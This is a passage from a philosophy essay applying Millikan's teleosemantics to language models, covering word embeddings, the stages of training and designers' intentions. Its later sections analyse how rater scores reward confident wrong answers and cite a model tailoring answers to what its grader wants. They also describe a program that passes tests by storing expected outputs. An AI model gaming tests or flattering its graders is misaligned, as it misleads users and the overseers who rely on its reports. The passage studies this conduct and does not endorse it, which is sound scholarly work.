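Raters and users do take part in an older partnership, the one between speakers and hearers of English. Millikan holds that statements stay in use because they give hearers true beliefs often enough, and that nobody could learn a language if too many of the sentences they heard were false. "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is therefore a false English sentence even if a model printed it because raters liked it. Withrington describes a similar case in fireflies, where *Photuris* females copy the flashes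 that *Photinus* females use to answer their mates, then eat the *Photinus* males that arrive. On Millikan's account the copied flash is false, because its meaning comes from the *Photinus* males and females that evolved to use it with each other. Still, the public meaning of a sentence doesn't settle what the states that produced it represent, or whether they represent anything.

### What word embeddings describe

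In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory (2026) gives a consumer-based analysis of a much simpler system, one that learns a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each word. Mallory presented an early stage of the project in a talk at Umeå University about Word2Vec, an algorithm that Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues published in 2013. Word2Vec has no attention heads and no later stage of training, so there are few places to look for a consumer.

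Word2Vec learns embeddings by making predictions about neighbouring words. In one common version, the program pairs each word in a text with the words near it, and mixes in made-up pairs whose second word it has drawn at random. It then learns to tell the real pairs from the made-up ones. Each word has one list of numbers, w, for its appearances as the first word of a pair, and another, c, for its appearances as the second. The program multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the results to get a score, s = w · c. The probability it gives to the pair's being real is

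p = 1/(1 + e^(−s))

Suppose a certain pair turns up r times among the real pairs and f times among the made-up ones. Its contribution to the loss is

−r ln p − f ln(1 − p)

which is lowest when p = r/(r + f), or equivalently when s = ln(r/f). If "Canberra" and "capital" form 60 real pairs and 20 made-up ones, the best probability is 0.75 and the best score is ln 3, about 1.1. If "Canberra" and "banana" form one real pair and 20 made-up ones, the best score is about −3. Gradient descent adjusts the numbers in both lists to bring the scores as close to these values as it can, though the lists are too short to fit every pair exactly.

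The scores thus depend on how often words occur together compared with how often they would by chance. Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg argued in 2014 that the method implicitly compresses a large table of these comparisons. *Semantic Holism and Word Representations in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) discusses this result, which others have contested.

Mallory argues that word embeddings both describe and direct. Millikan calls such representations "pushmi-pullyu", after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. She illustrates the difference between describing and directing with a grocery list. As an inventory, the list describes what is in the bag, and if the two don't match, the list is wrong. As a shopping list, it directs the shopper, and a mismatch means the shopper bought the wrong things. A hen's food call does both at once, since it brings the chicks to the hen and succeeds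 only if there is food there. The chicks can respond without combining a belief about the food with a desire to eat.

The step that computes the score can serve as the consumer of Word2Vec's embeddings. The embedding for "Canberra" has directive content because it leads this step to give "capital" a high score and "banana" a low one. Its descriptive content is that "Canberra" tends to occur near "capital" and not near "banana", since the scores lower the loss only if this is true. Mallory concludes that an embedding's descriptive content consists of facts about the contexts in which a word appears.

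The claim about direction may not be specific to embeddings. Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that if simple representations are pushmi-pullyu, the core principles of teleosemantics imply that all representations are. The conclusion about contexts does not depend on how that dispute ends.

Mallory also separates the content of a whole embedding from the contents of its features. For example, the embedding for "queen" describes the word's contexts as a whole, while the direction from "king" to "queen" and from "man" to "woman" could have its own content, such as a tendency to occur near "she" and not "he".

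Millikan also requires that changes in a representation correspond systematically to changes in what it represents. If a bee dances in a different direction, the nectar should be in a different direction too. Mallory argues that embeddings meet this requirement, because differences between embeddings correspond to differences in the facts about contexts. Shea (2013), in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, questions whether such correspondences play any substantive role in determining what a representation is about on Millikan's theory. If they don't, they are weak evidence that an embedding is about one thing and not another, and the case that embeddings are about contexts has to rest on what the consumer's success depended on.

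That case is strong for Word2Vec. The embedding for "Canberra" does not represent a city, because the city's location and what went on there affected the scoring step's success only through what people wrote. On Millikan's theory, the frog's signal represents food rather than small dark things, but the embedding represents only something about text. This is because a consumer-based theory extends content only as far into the world as the consumer's past successes require, and the scoring step's successes required only facts about words.

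The same reasoning applies to much of a pretrained language model, since its loss also depends only on text. Predicting a long passage takes more than knowing which words occur together, as the Othello models show, so some of the model's states may represent more than contexts. Post-training might extend the content of these states beyond text by changing what the later layers' success depends on.

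### Red hills, infected flies and oxygen

Paul Pietroski's 1992 objection to Millikan concerns imaginary creatures called kimu, which are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs in response to red. The state is pleasant, so every morning these kimu climb the nearest hill to see the sunrise or some red flowers. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, so the climbers escape them, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone.

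On Millikan's theory, the state represents that there are no snorf nearby, because their absence is what made climbing beneficial. Pietroski thinks it obviously represents red. Today's kimu may never have seen a snorf and might not recognise one. If someone plants a red flag among a crowd of snorf, the kimu will eagerly walk over to it.

Millikan accepts the odd result. She argues that a representation can be about something other than what causes it. Otherwise a tortoise could never think about food as food, because a plant's nutritional value is invisible. The philosopher Carolyn Price adds that avoiding snorf is a better reason for climbing a hill than seeing something red. But wanting to see red is reason enough, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and scientists may not be looking for good reasons when they ascribe content. Neander and Schulte object that in mainstream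 theories of vision, animals represent the surface features of objects before any deeper properties, whereas in Millikan's theory they sometimes don't represent the surface features at all.

The red flag is a good reason to prefer Pietroski's description when the aim is to predict behaviour in new circumstances. To predict what will activate the familiar-name feature, researchers need to know what it responds to. Millikan's description is more useful for explaining why training kept the feature, and for judging whether its activity caused errors in the rest of the model.

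A second objection is that her theory makes contents far too specific. An infected fly would not have helped a frog, and neither would a healthy fly with a hungry crow nearby. If the signal represents everything that success required, it represents food that is not infected, with no crow nearby, and so on. Neander makes the same point about male hoverflies, which chase females to mate. A chase contributed to later generations only if the female was fertile and lived long enough to lay eggs. It seems to follow that a male misrepresents a female if a bat is about to eat her.

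Millikan replies that the producer must also be able to detect the condition. Nothing that reaches a frog's eye carries the information that a fly is free of infection, so the frog's visual system can't have the function of signalling that. Martínez answers that producers generally can detect such specific conditions, in the relevant sense of "detect". A signal that makes food more likely also makes uninfected food more likely, so a loose notion of detection doesn't rule out detecting uninfected food.

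Papineau tries to limit contents by asking only what the consumer needs for its own specific function, which in the frog's case is catching flying insects. Bergman doubts that this helps, because the frog has no other system for making sure that its insects aren't poisonous, so it is unclear why the function isn't to catch insects that are safe to eat. Withrington would instead add the condition that a signal represents only what normally causes the producer to send it. This excludes crows and infections, but gives up part of Millikan's claim that the consumer's needs determine content. It would probably bring the content of the familiar-name feature back to the common name.

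A related problem is that no frog ever digested a fly without oxygen, so the signal might seem to represent that there is enough oxygen in the air. Bergman and others reply that content includes only conditions that differ from one signal to another, and oxygen is present whether or not the frog's detector is active, and wherever the fly is. In Withrington's version of the reply, content comes from the least detailed explanation of the consumer's success, and background conditions appear only in more detailed ones. Both versions work for oxygen, but they are less reliable when a background condition is the main reason for the success.

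### When raters don't check sources

The question-answering model's success in post-training depended partly on its raters' habits. Suppose it gives 100 flat answers about familiar names. The 80 correct answers score 9. Raters look up 5 of the wrong ones and give them 2, but accept the other 15 without checking and give them 8. If the average score for all the model's answers is 5, answers that score above 5 strengthen the habit of answering flatly and answers that score below 5 weaken it, roughly in proportion to their distance from 5. Suppose the model also gives 100 flat answers about obscure names, where it is usually wrong and raters seldom check.

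| Flat answers | Familiar names | Obscure names |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, +4 each | 80 answers, +320 | 20 answers, +80 |
| Wrong and unchecked, +3 each | 15 answers, +45 | 70 answers, +210 |
| Wrong and checked, −3 each | 5 answers, −15 | 10 answers, −30 |
| Total | +350 | +260 |
| Total if raters had checked every answer | +260 | −160 |

Someone could object that every success in the table required either a correct answer or a rater who didn't check it. A feature that leads to flat answers would then represent something like "this is right, or nobody will look it up". That description resembles "a fly that is uninfected and has no crow nearby".

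For familiar names, the reply about oxygen works well. If raters check hedged answers as rarely as unhedged ones, their failure to check is a background condition that doesn't vary with the signal. Correct answers also accounted for most of the habit's reinforcement, and the habit would have grown stronger even if raters had checked everything. It is reasonable to say that the later layers' success depended on the answer being correct.

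For obscure names, the raters' trust was the main reason the habit grew stronger, so it is more than a background condition. The 20 correct answers supplied only 80 of the 290 points that strengthened the habit, and thorough checking would have weakened it. In Millikan's example of blinking, rare successes can give a reflex its function, but only if they are what preserved it. The correct answers were too few to preserve the habit, so the example does not support choosing correctness as the condition. The condition that best explains the later layers' success is that raters would find the answer believable. Unlike the raters' general failure to check, this varies from one answer to another, so the reply about oxygen does not exclude it.

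Millikan's reply about detection adds another test. Researchers could sort wrong answers about obscure names into those that raters believed and those they doubted, then compare the activity of the feature that leads to flat answers in each group. If the activity is higher for the answers raters believed, the feature could represent that a rater will believe the answer. If there is no difference, the feature was never sensitive to what raters believe, and a description closer to the input, such as the kind of name in the question, fits it better.

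## Assigning functions when a language model is trained in several stages

People who say a language model "just predicts the next token" are usually thinking of pretraining, while people who say it answers questions are thinking of later training. Each group may be right about the stage it has in mind. To decide what the finished question-answering model is for, we need to know which stage determines a model's function and what happens to the functions it acquired in earlier stages.

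The phrase is also ambiguous. The model outputs probabilities for the next token at every stage, including when a user asks it a question. But a probability for a token is a prediction only if it is meant to match how some text continues. In the earlier example, 60% of forum writers name Sydney as Australia's capital. If the other 40% write "Canberra" and the pretrained model matches these shares, its average loss on the city's name is −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4, or about 0.67. Raters then reward "Canberra", and post-training lowers the probability of "Sydney" to 0.05, even in text written like those posts. The average loss on the original posts rises to about 1.82. If the model were still for predicting text, post-training would have damaged it. It seems more natural to say that the model now has a different function.

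### Why pretraining may give only text-bound functions

A function is text-bound if success depends only on what text contains, and world-involving if success depends on something outside text. Jumbly Grindrod argues in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that a world-involving function is hard to find in pretraining, because the task is to predict missing words and so concerns only how words relate to one another. Butlin held this view in 2021 but has since modified it.

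Grindrod supports the claim by imagining a model trained on text in a sophisticated artificial language in which no expression refers to anything. The model would probably predict the next token very well, and could write new text that fitted the same patterns. So success at prediction does not require a connection between words and things.

This shows that a model can learn to predict without tracking a world, but not that a model trained on English learned that way. Many patterns in English text exist because of how the world is, and a model might have learned some of them by tracking the world.

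In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Iwan Williams argues more directly that pretraining does nothing to discourage a false continuation when it is the likeliest one. Where common usage is inaccurate, a model lowers its loss by matching the usage rather than the truth. By Sober's test, training therefore selected for matching usage, and it produced true answers only because usage is often accurate.

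Grindrod argues that the model's answers can still have meaning. On Millikan's theory, a word keeps its public function when that function helps explain why someone reproduced it. Grindrod thinks a language model can meet this condition, because pretraining makes the model sensitive to the factors that led people to use a word. A program that only looks up which word most often follows the last one would not meet it.

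### Tracking a world in order to predict text

Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world could be an efficient way to predict text. For instance, some internal grasp of physics would help a model predict the words of a physics textbook. If so, selection for prediction would also favour states that track physical facts, much as selection for reproduction favours good eyesight.

Their main evidence is Othello-GPT, a model that Li and colleagues trained in 2022 on lists of Othello moves such as "F5 D6 C3", without any description of the board or the rules. The researchers then trained probes, small separate networks that read information from a model's internal activity. The probes identified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. But a probe might have recovered the moves from the activity and computed the board itself. To rule this out,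 the researchers altered the activity that seemed to record a square's colour. The model's predictions changed to match, and some of the moves it now predicted were illegal on the real board. In another test, the researchers removed from the training data all games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, and the model played those games as well as the others.

The alterations show that Othello-GPT's predictions depend on its internal board. Training adjusted the weights based only on those predictions, so the board very probably persisted because it improved them, as a selected-effects function requires.

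It is less clear how much of this carries over to Canberra. Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge that the rules of Othello resemble a grammar that allows some moves and forbids others. The moves also determine the position completely, whereas no amount of text guarantees that its writers are right about the capital. Goldstein and Levinstein also mention later work by Vafa and colleagues, who found that models that pass the usual tests can still differ in how coherent their internal models are.

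The model may still contain a record of capitals. Quiz books, embassy addresses, news from parliament and school essays all mention Canberra in different words. A single record that Canberra is the capital would help to predict all of them, whereas the model would have to learn separate word pairings one at a time. However, a record of which city writers *take* to be the capital would help just as much, even if all the writers were wrong. Pretraining therefore gives good reason to credit the model with tracking writers' shared picture of the world, but weaker reason to credit it with tracking the world itself.

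Coelho Mollo and Millière are similarly cautious about pretraining in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (final version February 2026). In their summary of the paper, they propose only tentatively that text prediction can be enough, and they find this most plausible in formally constrained domains such as board games.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also consider tasks that a model picks up from its prompt. They call next-token prediction the model's proximate function, and contrast it with ultimate functions, whose success depends on something outside language. In an experiment by Patel and Pavlick, a prompt paired some colour names with numerical codes for the colours, and GPT-3 had to supply the code for a new name. Its success depended on what the colour was like. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model can work towards an ultimate function like this while answering, without any change to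 its weights.

This is hard to fit into a selected-effects theory, because if no weights change, nothing persists because of the success. Millikan's theory offers a way round this. A chameleon's skin may show a pattern that no chameleon has shown before, but the pattern is still for concealment, because selection favoured the mechanism that matches skin to surroundings. Similarly, pretraining may have favoured a mechanism that works out a task from examples and continues it. The colour task would then take its function from that mechanism. But the mechanism persisted because it predicted how lists in the training text went on, so we still have to ask whether the task's function extends beyond text.

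### Which match the model relies on

Researchers often find that they can pair a model's internal states with things in the world so that relations among the states match relations among the things. Similar colours, for instance, produce similar patterns of activity. Philosophers call such a pairing a structural correspondence. These correspondences are too common to show much by themselves. For example, distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy.

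Williams therefore adds two conditions. First, later processing must be sensitive to the internal relation. Neurons may differ slightly in hue, for example, but no process in the brain reacts to those differences, so they represent nothing. Second, the system's success must depend on how close the match is. Williams uses the history of training to determine what counts as success. A model that has only been pretrained succeeds when it gives probable continuations. After post-training on human feedback, it can also have tasks at which it succeeds only by giving true answers.

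A pretrained model may still use facts. Suppose the text so far suggests that the writer is bad at geography, and the writer is about to name a capital city. The model might start from the actual capital and then adjust its answer away from the truth to predict the writer's mistake. Or it might rely on pairings between words and never use the actual capitals.

To test whether a model relies on the match between its internal map of countries and cities and the real capitals, researchers could adjust the map in two ways. One adjustment would move "Australia" closer to "Canberra", to fit the real capitals. The other would move it closer to "Sydney", to fit how often the names occur together. If the first adjustment improves the model's predictions more across many kinds of text, the model relies on the match with the real capitals. For a model with post-training, the researchers would instead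 measure which adjustment leads to more true answers.

Chen and colleagues came close to running the proposed test in 2023. When they moved two models' internal activity for a city away from the values that fitted its actual coordinates, the models became much worse at naming the city's country. Moving the activity towards those values helped only slightly. Williams thinks the researchers should have measured success by the probability of the continuation rather than by the true answer, because the models had no training on human feedback. Williams also points out that they didn't compare this effect with the effect of disturbing a match to word statistics. The experiment is good evidence that the internal map affects answers, but it doesn't show whether the map's function is to track places or how people write about them. The proposed test also can't separate facts from shared beliefs about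 them unless some of those beliefs are wrong.

### Post-training for accuracy

Coelho Mollo and Millière rest most of their case on post-training. They hold that an internal state is about something in the world if it carries information about that thing and selection kept it for that reason. The information can be indirect. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because of what others have said and written. A model's training text connects the model to the world in the same way.

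The requirement about selection is harder to meet. According to *The Vector Grounding Problem*, training a model to be factually accurate meets it, because an answer's accuracy depends on the world. States that help the model give true answers persist through this training because of the information they carry.

Grindrod finds it odd that fine-tuning, a "relatively marginal procedure", should determine whether a model has content. Large pretrained models were already impressive without it. GPT-3, for example, did better on a range of language tasks than earlier fine-tuned models. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that impressiveness and content are separate matters, since many simple organisms have internal states with content, and a system without content might still produce impressive outputs. A procedure matters for content if it introduces a standard that depends on the world, however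 little it adds to the model's abilities.

That answer is right about the theory, because functions depend on why something persisted, and a short period of selection can explain that as well as a long one. But another version of Grindrod's worry is harder to dismiss. Pretraining built almost everything inside the network, and post-training may leave much of it unchanged. It is not obvious that a late change to some of the weights gives new functions to the parts it didn't alter.

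### What happens to the old functions

A thing's function can change. Play-Doh was a wallpaper cleaner until its makers began to develop it as a toy. Grzankowski and colleagues hold that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning also change a language model's function, because engineers then optimise it for answering questions or giving advice. *The Vector Grounding Problem* applies similar reasoning to robots. In a system called SayCan, a language model breaks a spoken instruction into steps that a robot can carry out, but no one trains the model further on whether the robot succeeds. The model therefore has a new use but no new function, like WD-40 when people use it as a lubricant. For a later system, RT-2, engineers trained a model to turn images and instructions into movements, which plausibly gave its internal states new functions.

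Grzankowski and colleagues add an argument from explanation. One model may be good at questions about baseball and another at baking advice. "It predicts the next token" is true of both, so it cannot explain why the baseball model is no help with whisking an egg. This argument is weaker than the one from development, because "it predicts the next token of baseball writing" would explain the difference without mentioning any function except prediction.

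Their comparison with genes is more useful. Some biologists once tried to explain evolution entirely in terms of genes. Critics replied that selection also depends on how whole organisms fare in their surroundings. Similarly, a model's function may depend on more than tokens, even though the model assembles its answer token by token.

The arithmetic of post-training supports this. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

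log p(answer) = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ

In the simplest methods of reinforcement learning, the training program multiplies the gradient for every token in an answer by the same number, the answer's score minus the average score. If "It is Canberra" scores 9 and the average is 5, the gradients for "It" and "Canberra" are both multiplied by 4. In pretraining, by contrast, "It" has its own loss, which depends on whether the writer used that word at that point. Post-training therefore strengthens a token according to how the whole answer scored, which is a good reason to describe the model's later function in terms of answers.

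To assign functions to the parts of a model, we need a rule for which period of training counts. In the early 1990s, Paul Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith developed versions of the selected-effects theory in which only fairly recent selection counts. A trait's function is then the effect that explains why selection has recently maintained it, whatever first brought it about. If we applied this rule by date alone, every part of a model would have only the function it served in post-training.

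However, recent selection may not have acted on every trait. If no variant of an organ has appeared for a long time, selection has had no worse versions to remove, yet the organ still seems to have its function. Similarly, if raters never ask for poetry during post-training, the parts of the model that handle rhyme may not affect any of the scored answers. Those parts would then stay much as they were, but not because post-training rewarded rhyming.

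A better rule for networks is to take a part's function from the last training stage in which its effects influenced whether it stayed. Under this rule, the parts of the question-answering model that handle rhyme keep their function from pretraining, but other parts do not.

| Item | Function after pretraining | What post-training does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | Giving probabilities that match how text continues | Favours answers with high scores, even where they match text less well | A new function largely replaces the old one |
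| Head that copies the country's name | Copying the name to where the answer starts | Keeps the copying, because good answers need it | The same specific function, now as a means to good answers |
| Familiar-name feature | Signalling a common name, which helped to predict flat statements | Keeps the signal, because it leads to flat answers that raters like | The same specific function with a different later effect |
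| Parts that reproduce common mistakes | Predicting what misinformed writers say | Weakens them where they affect answers, and leaves them alone elsewhere | The old function survives only where post-training did not reach |

An old function can disappear, continue as a means to something else, or survive in only some components. Neander's distinction between specific functions and later ones helps explain why people disagree about this. Someone who looks at the attention head sees far less change between the stages than someone who looks at the whole model.

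Even for the whole model, the replacement may be incomplete. Engineers commonly subtract a penalty from the score when the model drifts from its pretrained version. In a simple form, the adjusted score is

r − β ln(p/p₀)

where p₀ is the probability that the pretrained model gave the answer, p is its probability now, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If an answer scores 9, its probability has doubled and β is 2, the adjusted score is about 7.6. Training under this penalty goes on favouring answers that the pretrained model would also have found likely. Resembling ordinary text then remains part of what keeps the weights as they are.

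Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, objects to making a model's content depend on which training stages it has been through. If a pretrained model were already so good that post-training changed nothing, the models before and after post-training would be identical, yet on this view only the later one would have content about the world. Since engineers constantly copy and back up models, Søgaard thinks this leads to absurd results, with some copies understanding language and others not.

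Copying alone poses no problem, because a copy has its weights as a result of the training that shaped the original. It therefore shares the original's history, just as a new heart shares the history of earlier hearts. Post-training that ends with the weights unchanged is a harder case, but the rule above can handle it. If every answer got the same score, the score minus the average was always zero, so no update took place. Post-training then explains nothing about the weights, and neither model gained a function from it, so the two do not differ. If the scores varied, and updates repeatedly disturbed the weights and brought them back, post-training helped keep the weights where they were. It is then less absurd for the models to differ in function, because different things explain their weights.

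Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a model that goes through pretraining only but ends up, by coincidence, with exactly the same weights as a model that has had both stages. They accept that the first model would have only the content that pretraining can supply. This is odd, but anyone who ties functions to history has to accept something like it. It is a drawback for engineers who would like to read functions from the weights alone.

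### What raters' scores select for

After post-training, the whole question-answering model is for giving answers that score well. This leaves open whether it is for giving true answers. Williams holds that human feedback selects against unsuitable answers because they are unsuitable, which would include false ones, but Goldstein and Levinstein describe the same stage as training a model to tell people what they want to hear.

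A reward model shows how both descriptions can be partly right. Engineers often train one on comparisons, in which a rater sees two answers and picks the better. The reward model gives each answer a number, and the difference between the numbers determines the predicted chance that raters prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose that on obscure subjects, raters prefer a correct flat answer to a correct hedged one 80% of the time. The flat answer's score is then higher by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. Suppose they also prefer a wrong flat answer to a correct hedged one 60% of the time, which puts the wrong answer's score about 0.41 above the hedged one's. The correct flat answer therefore scores about 0.98 higher than the wrong flat one, so raters should prefer it about 73% of the time.

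Correctness and flat wording each raise an answer's score when the other is held fixed, so by Sober's test the scores favour both. Flat wording has the stronger effect, so a model trained on these scores would learn to prefer a wrong flat answer to a correct hedged one.

Even the 0.98 may not be a reward for truth, because raters who don't look up an answer can respond only to signs of correctness, such as details that fit together. Researchers could compare these raters with those who check. If only the raters who checked preferred correct answers, correctness affected the scores through their checking, and the argument in *The Vector Grounding Problem* applies. If the others preferred correct answers just as strongly, training may have selected for coherent detail instead. The argument is therefore strongest on subjects that raters know or check, and doesn't cover everything the model says.

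High scores from raters also don't show that the model is for winning approval as such. If nothing in the training prompts indicated who would judge an answer or what they liked, the model may have had no way to track approval separately from the kinds of answer that raters approved of. Habits of being flat, detailed and polite would have earned the same scores. To conclude that a model tracks approval itself, researchers need evidence that its answers change with what it thinks the grader wants, as Højmark and colleagues found for late copies of o3, and that this sensitivity helped to earn the scores.

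The model may also track something that no ordinary description fits. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the contents of a model's states could be partly "alien", because its training differs so much from a human life. A feature that training preserved because of raters' scores might track something like "a claim that a stranger would not reject after considering it for a few minutes". People have no word for this because they seldom need one, but it might describe the feature better than "true" or "approved".

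### What automatic checks select for

Some rewards involve no rater. If a model writes a program, engineers can run it on test cases and reward the model when the program passes. The result depends on what the program does, not on how confident or pleasant the model's explanation sounds. Test results are therefore a firmer basis than a rater's approval for saying that the model's states track how programs behave, though they support this claim only for programs, which are a fairly small part of the world.

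Passing the tests is still a proxy for writing a correct program. A model asked for a program that sorts lists could pass by writing one that only stores the right outputs for the three lists in the tests. More tests reduce the problem if they vary and the model can't see them in advance. A program that gives the right result for 90% of inputs passes 10 randomly chosen tests about 35% of the time, but passes 50 only about 0.5% of the time. Adding raters doesn't help in this way if they all share a mistaken belief, and neither does adding tests if the person who wrote them misunderstood what the program was for.

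Engineers could also train the question-answering model by automatically comparing its answers with a list of correct ones. Suppose an answer earns 1 if it names the city on the list and 0 otherwise. "Canberra" and "I think it may be Canberra" both earn 1, so sounding confident no longer raises the score. If the list is out of date, though, training favours naming the old capital.

The model might still give confident wrong answers. Suppose it is asked 100 questions on obscure subjects, guesses on 50 of them and gets 10 right, and says "I don't know" to the other 50. The average score is 0.1, so each correct guess is 0.9 above the average and every other response is 0.1 below it.

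| Response | Number | Total above or below the average |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guess | 10 | +9 |
| Wrong guess | 40 | −4 |
| "I don't know" | 50 | −5 |

Guessing gains 5 overall and admitting ignorance loses 5, so the model learns to guess even though most of its guesses are wrong. The gain comes entirely from the correct guesses. Wrong guesses weaken the habit here, whereas wrong answers strengthened the habit of answering flatly when raters seldom checked obscure answers. Guessing is therefore like Millikan's example of blinking, and its function is to produce correct answers. When a guess is wrong, the habit has failed to perform its function, even though nothing in the model has malfunctioned. If the model trained on raters' scores gives the same wrong answer and a rater believes it, the answer has done what kept that model's habit going.

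## Deciding what the designers' intentions add

Even if a rater believes a wrong answer, the designers didn't build the model to give it, and most people would say the model is for giving correct answers. The designers' wishes could affect the model's function because they made the model for a purpose, because people use it for that purpose, or because developers keep the models that serve it. All three reasons usually apply together, as they do for a hammer. When only some apply, whether a confident wrong answer counts as a failure depends on which reason determines the model's function.

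### What the makers meant the model for

A kettle that has never boiled water is still for boiling water, because someone made it for that. On the standard definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an artefact is an object that someone made intentionally for some purpose. The idea goes back to Aristotle, who held that natural things have their origin in themselves, while crafted things have theirs in a craftsperson who has their form in mind. On this view, the maker's purpose gives an artefact its function, as natural selection does for a heart. It can give a function to the first kettle, which had no ancestors, and to a kettle that leaks.

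Wheeler argues in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* that a language model's output can be true or false because its designers made it to produce true sentences relevant to people's questions. Some writers hold instead that the output means nothing in itself, although readers can interpret it, as they might interpret a rock that looks like a face. The philosopher Steffen Koch replied to them that a model's names get their reference from the training text, much as someone who has only overheard a name can use it to refer to the same person. Wheeler rejects Koch's reply because training uses people's posts only as data about which words follow which. Someone could likewise count the "and"s in philosophy books without caring what the books argue.

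The designers do not need to have any particular answer in mind. Wheeler imagines a father and son, both called Samuel, who share an email account. When their bank's computer sends a "Message for SAMUEL", the name refers to one of them, though no employee was thinking of either. The standing intentions of the bank and its customers are enough to determine which one. Similarly, a thermostat that displays "The temperature is 70.3 F" can state a truth without intending anything, because its designers meant it to state truths.

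The thermostat is a slightly misleading comparison, because its engineers chose the sensor and connected it to the display, so they know why the display matches the temperature. The designers of a language model choose the network, the text and the rewards, but gradient descent sets the weights, so nobody had the finished model's form in mind. The whole model can still have an intended function, just as brewers made beer on purpose for thousands of years without knowing what yeast was. But it is harder to see how the designers' intentions could give functions to the model's parts.

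Wheeler also relies on the designers having succeeded, and it matters how much success the theory requires. If a model is for giving true answers only on subjects where it mostly does so, then it isn't for giving true answers about obscure subjects, where it is usually wrong. If success is irrelevant, functions become too easy to create, since someone could give a pebble the function of forecasting the weather just by intending it to. A reasonable middle position is that makers must do something that gives the thing a real chance of serving their purpose. The designers of the question-answering model did this, because their raters mostly rewarded correct answers.

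On this view, a confident wrong answer is a failure caused by the design rather than by a broken part. Suppose every thermostat of a certain make reads two degrees high because the designers put the sensor next to a warm component. Each one is exactly as they designed it but fails to do what it is for, so fixing it requires a new design rather than a repair. The question-answering model's wrong answers are similar, because every copy gives them and the fault lies in how the designers set up the scoring.

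### How a product inherits a function

Wheeler takes the term "proper function" from Millikan, whose basic proper functions involve no designer. Millikan also describes derived proper functions, which a product inherits from whatever produced it, and these suit Wheeler's claim better. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, explains them with Millikan's example of the chameleon. The mechanism that matches a chameleon's skin to its surroundings has a relational function, since the right colour depends on what the chameleon is sitting on. Millikan calls the thing to be matched the adaptor. When the adaptor is a green leaf, the mechanism temporarily has the function of producing green.

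A product of such a mechanism inherits a function if:

1. the producer has the functions of making the product and of bringing about some later effect;
2. the producer brings about the later effect by first making the product; and
3. it made the product in roughly the way that explains how such producers have succeeded in the past.

The honeybee's dancing mechanism, for example, produces dances that send other bees to nectar so that they bring it in. A dance that signals south-east therefore inherits the functions of sending bees south-east and bringing in nectar.

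For Millikan, intentions also have functions, roughly to bring about what is intended. Suppose the designers intend to build a model and use it to give people correct answers. The model inherits the function of giving correct answers from the intention that produced it. If the company also hopes that its junior engineers will learn from the project, the model does not inherit that purpose, because they learn by building the model rather than by means of the finished product. But if the company hopes that good answers will attract subscribers, the model does inherit the function of attracting them, and the intention has produced a chain of functions, as the antelopes' haemoglobin did.

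The requirement about how the product came about is harder to apply. Intentions normally succeed when people know what they are doing and things go to plan. The plan here was for correct answers to receive the high scores, and for familiar subjects they mostly did. For obscure ones, the raters' trust strengthened the habit of answering without hedging, which nobody had planned. Under the definition, the process only has to roughly match the normal way intentions succeed, and Roloff notes that how closely is left undefined. The whole model may therefore inherit the function of answering correctly, even if its habit of guessing about obscure people does not.

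The training program is also a producer. Its function is relational, because engineers wrote it to make models that do well on whatever targets it receives. When the targets are raters' scores, the program's function is to make a model that those raters score highly. The model therefore inherits one function from the designers' plan and another from the program that carried out the plan.

Similarly, a chameleon whose faulty eyes made a green leaf look brown would turn brown, matching the signal from its eyes but not the leaf. Most people would say that the colour had failed at its function, since the signal matters only as a means of matching the leaf. By the same reasoning, the designers' aim should take priority over the raters' scores. The comparison is imperfect because the chameleon's colouring mechanism evolved to match surfaces, whereas the training program fits any targets and has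 no special connection with correct answers except through this company's plan.

Garson accepts that derived functions are well defined but considers them a clumsy addition that gives a lesser rank of function to things the main theory leaves out. Roloff replies that they are only redescriptions of relational functions. If a chameleon's mechanism is for matching the background and the background is green, then it is for producing green, and no extra theory is necessary. That seems right about chameleons, but extending it to models requires a further premise, that human intentions have selected-effects functions of their own. Someone could accept Roloff's reply without accepting that premise.

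### What people use the model for

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, an abstract for a 2026 philosophy conference, proposes to base a model's functions on what people design, deploy or use it for, instead of on its training history. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the "deployment function" of answering them, even if its training only ever rewarded next-token prediction. The company may not have trained the model itself, and may deploy it for a purpose that its makers never considered.

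The account also applies to components, whose function is whatever they do to help the system perform its deployment function. This is a reply to Hurshman, who argued in *Do Opaque Algorithms Have Functions?* (2024) that the components of opaque neural networks get no functions from anyone's intentions. An engineer fits a valve to a pump because they believe it will stop water from flowing back, but no engineer has such a belief about a pattern of activity that emerged during training.

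*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* answers with the example of Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater. Some of its minerals form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans could not have known this, but on the deployment account, the minerals still had the function of forming those structures, because the structures helped the concrete do what the Romans wanted.

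If we agree that the minerals had a function and not merely a useful effect, the example shows that a part can have a function nobody has thought of, but not that the function came from intentions rather than history. If Roman builders kept to the recipe because their harbour walls lasted, the plates help to explain why later batches contained the same minerals, and the minerals have the same function under the selected-effects theory. The two theories disagree about the first batch, whose minerals had a deployment function as soon as someone meant the concrete for the sea, but no selected-effects function yet.

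A network example can also show how the theories differ. Suppose a feature that marks dates made no difference to the loss and persisted only because nothing changed it. A company then deploys the model to answer history questions, and the feature helps. The feature acquires a deployment function on the day of the launch, although training never selected it for anything.

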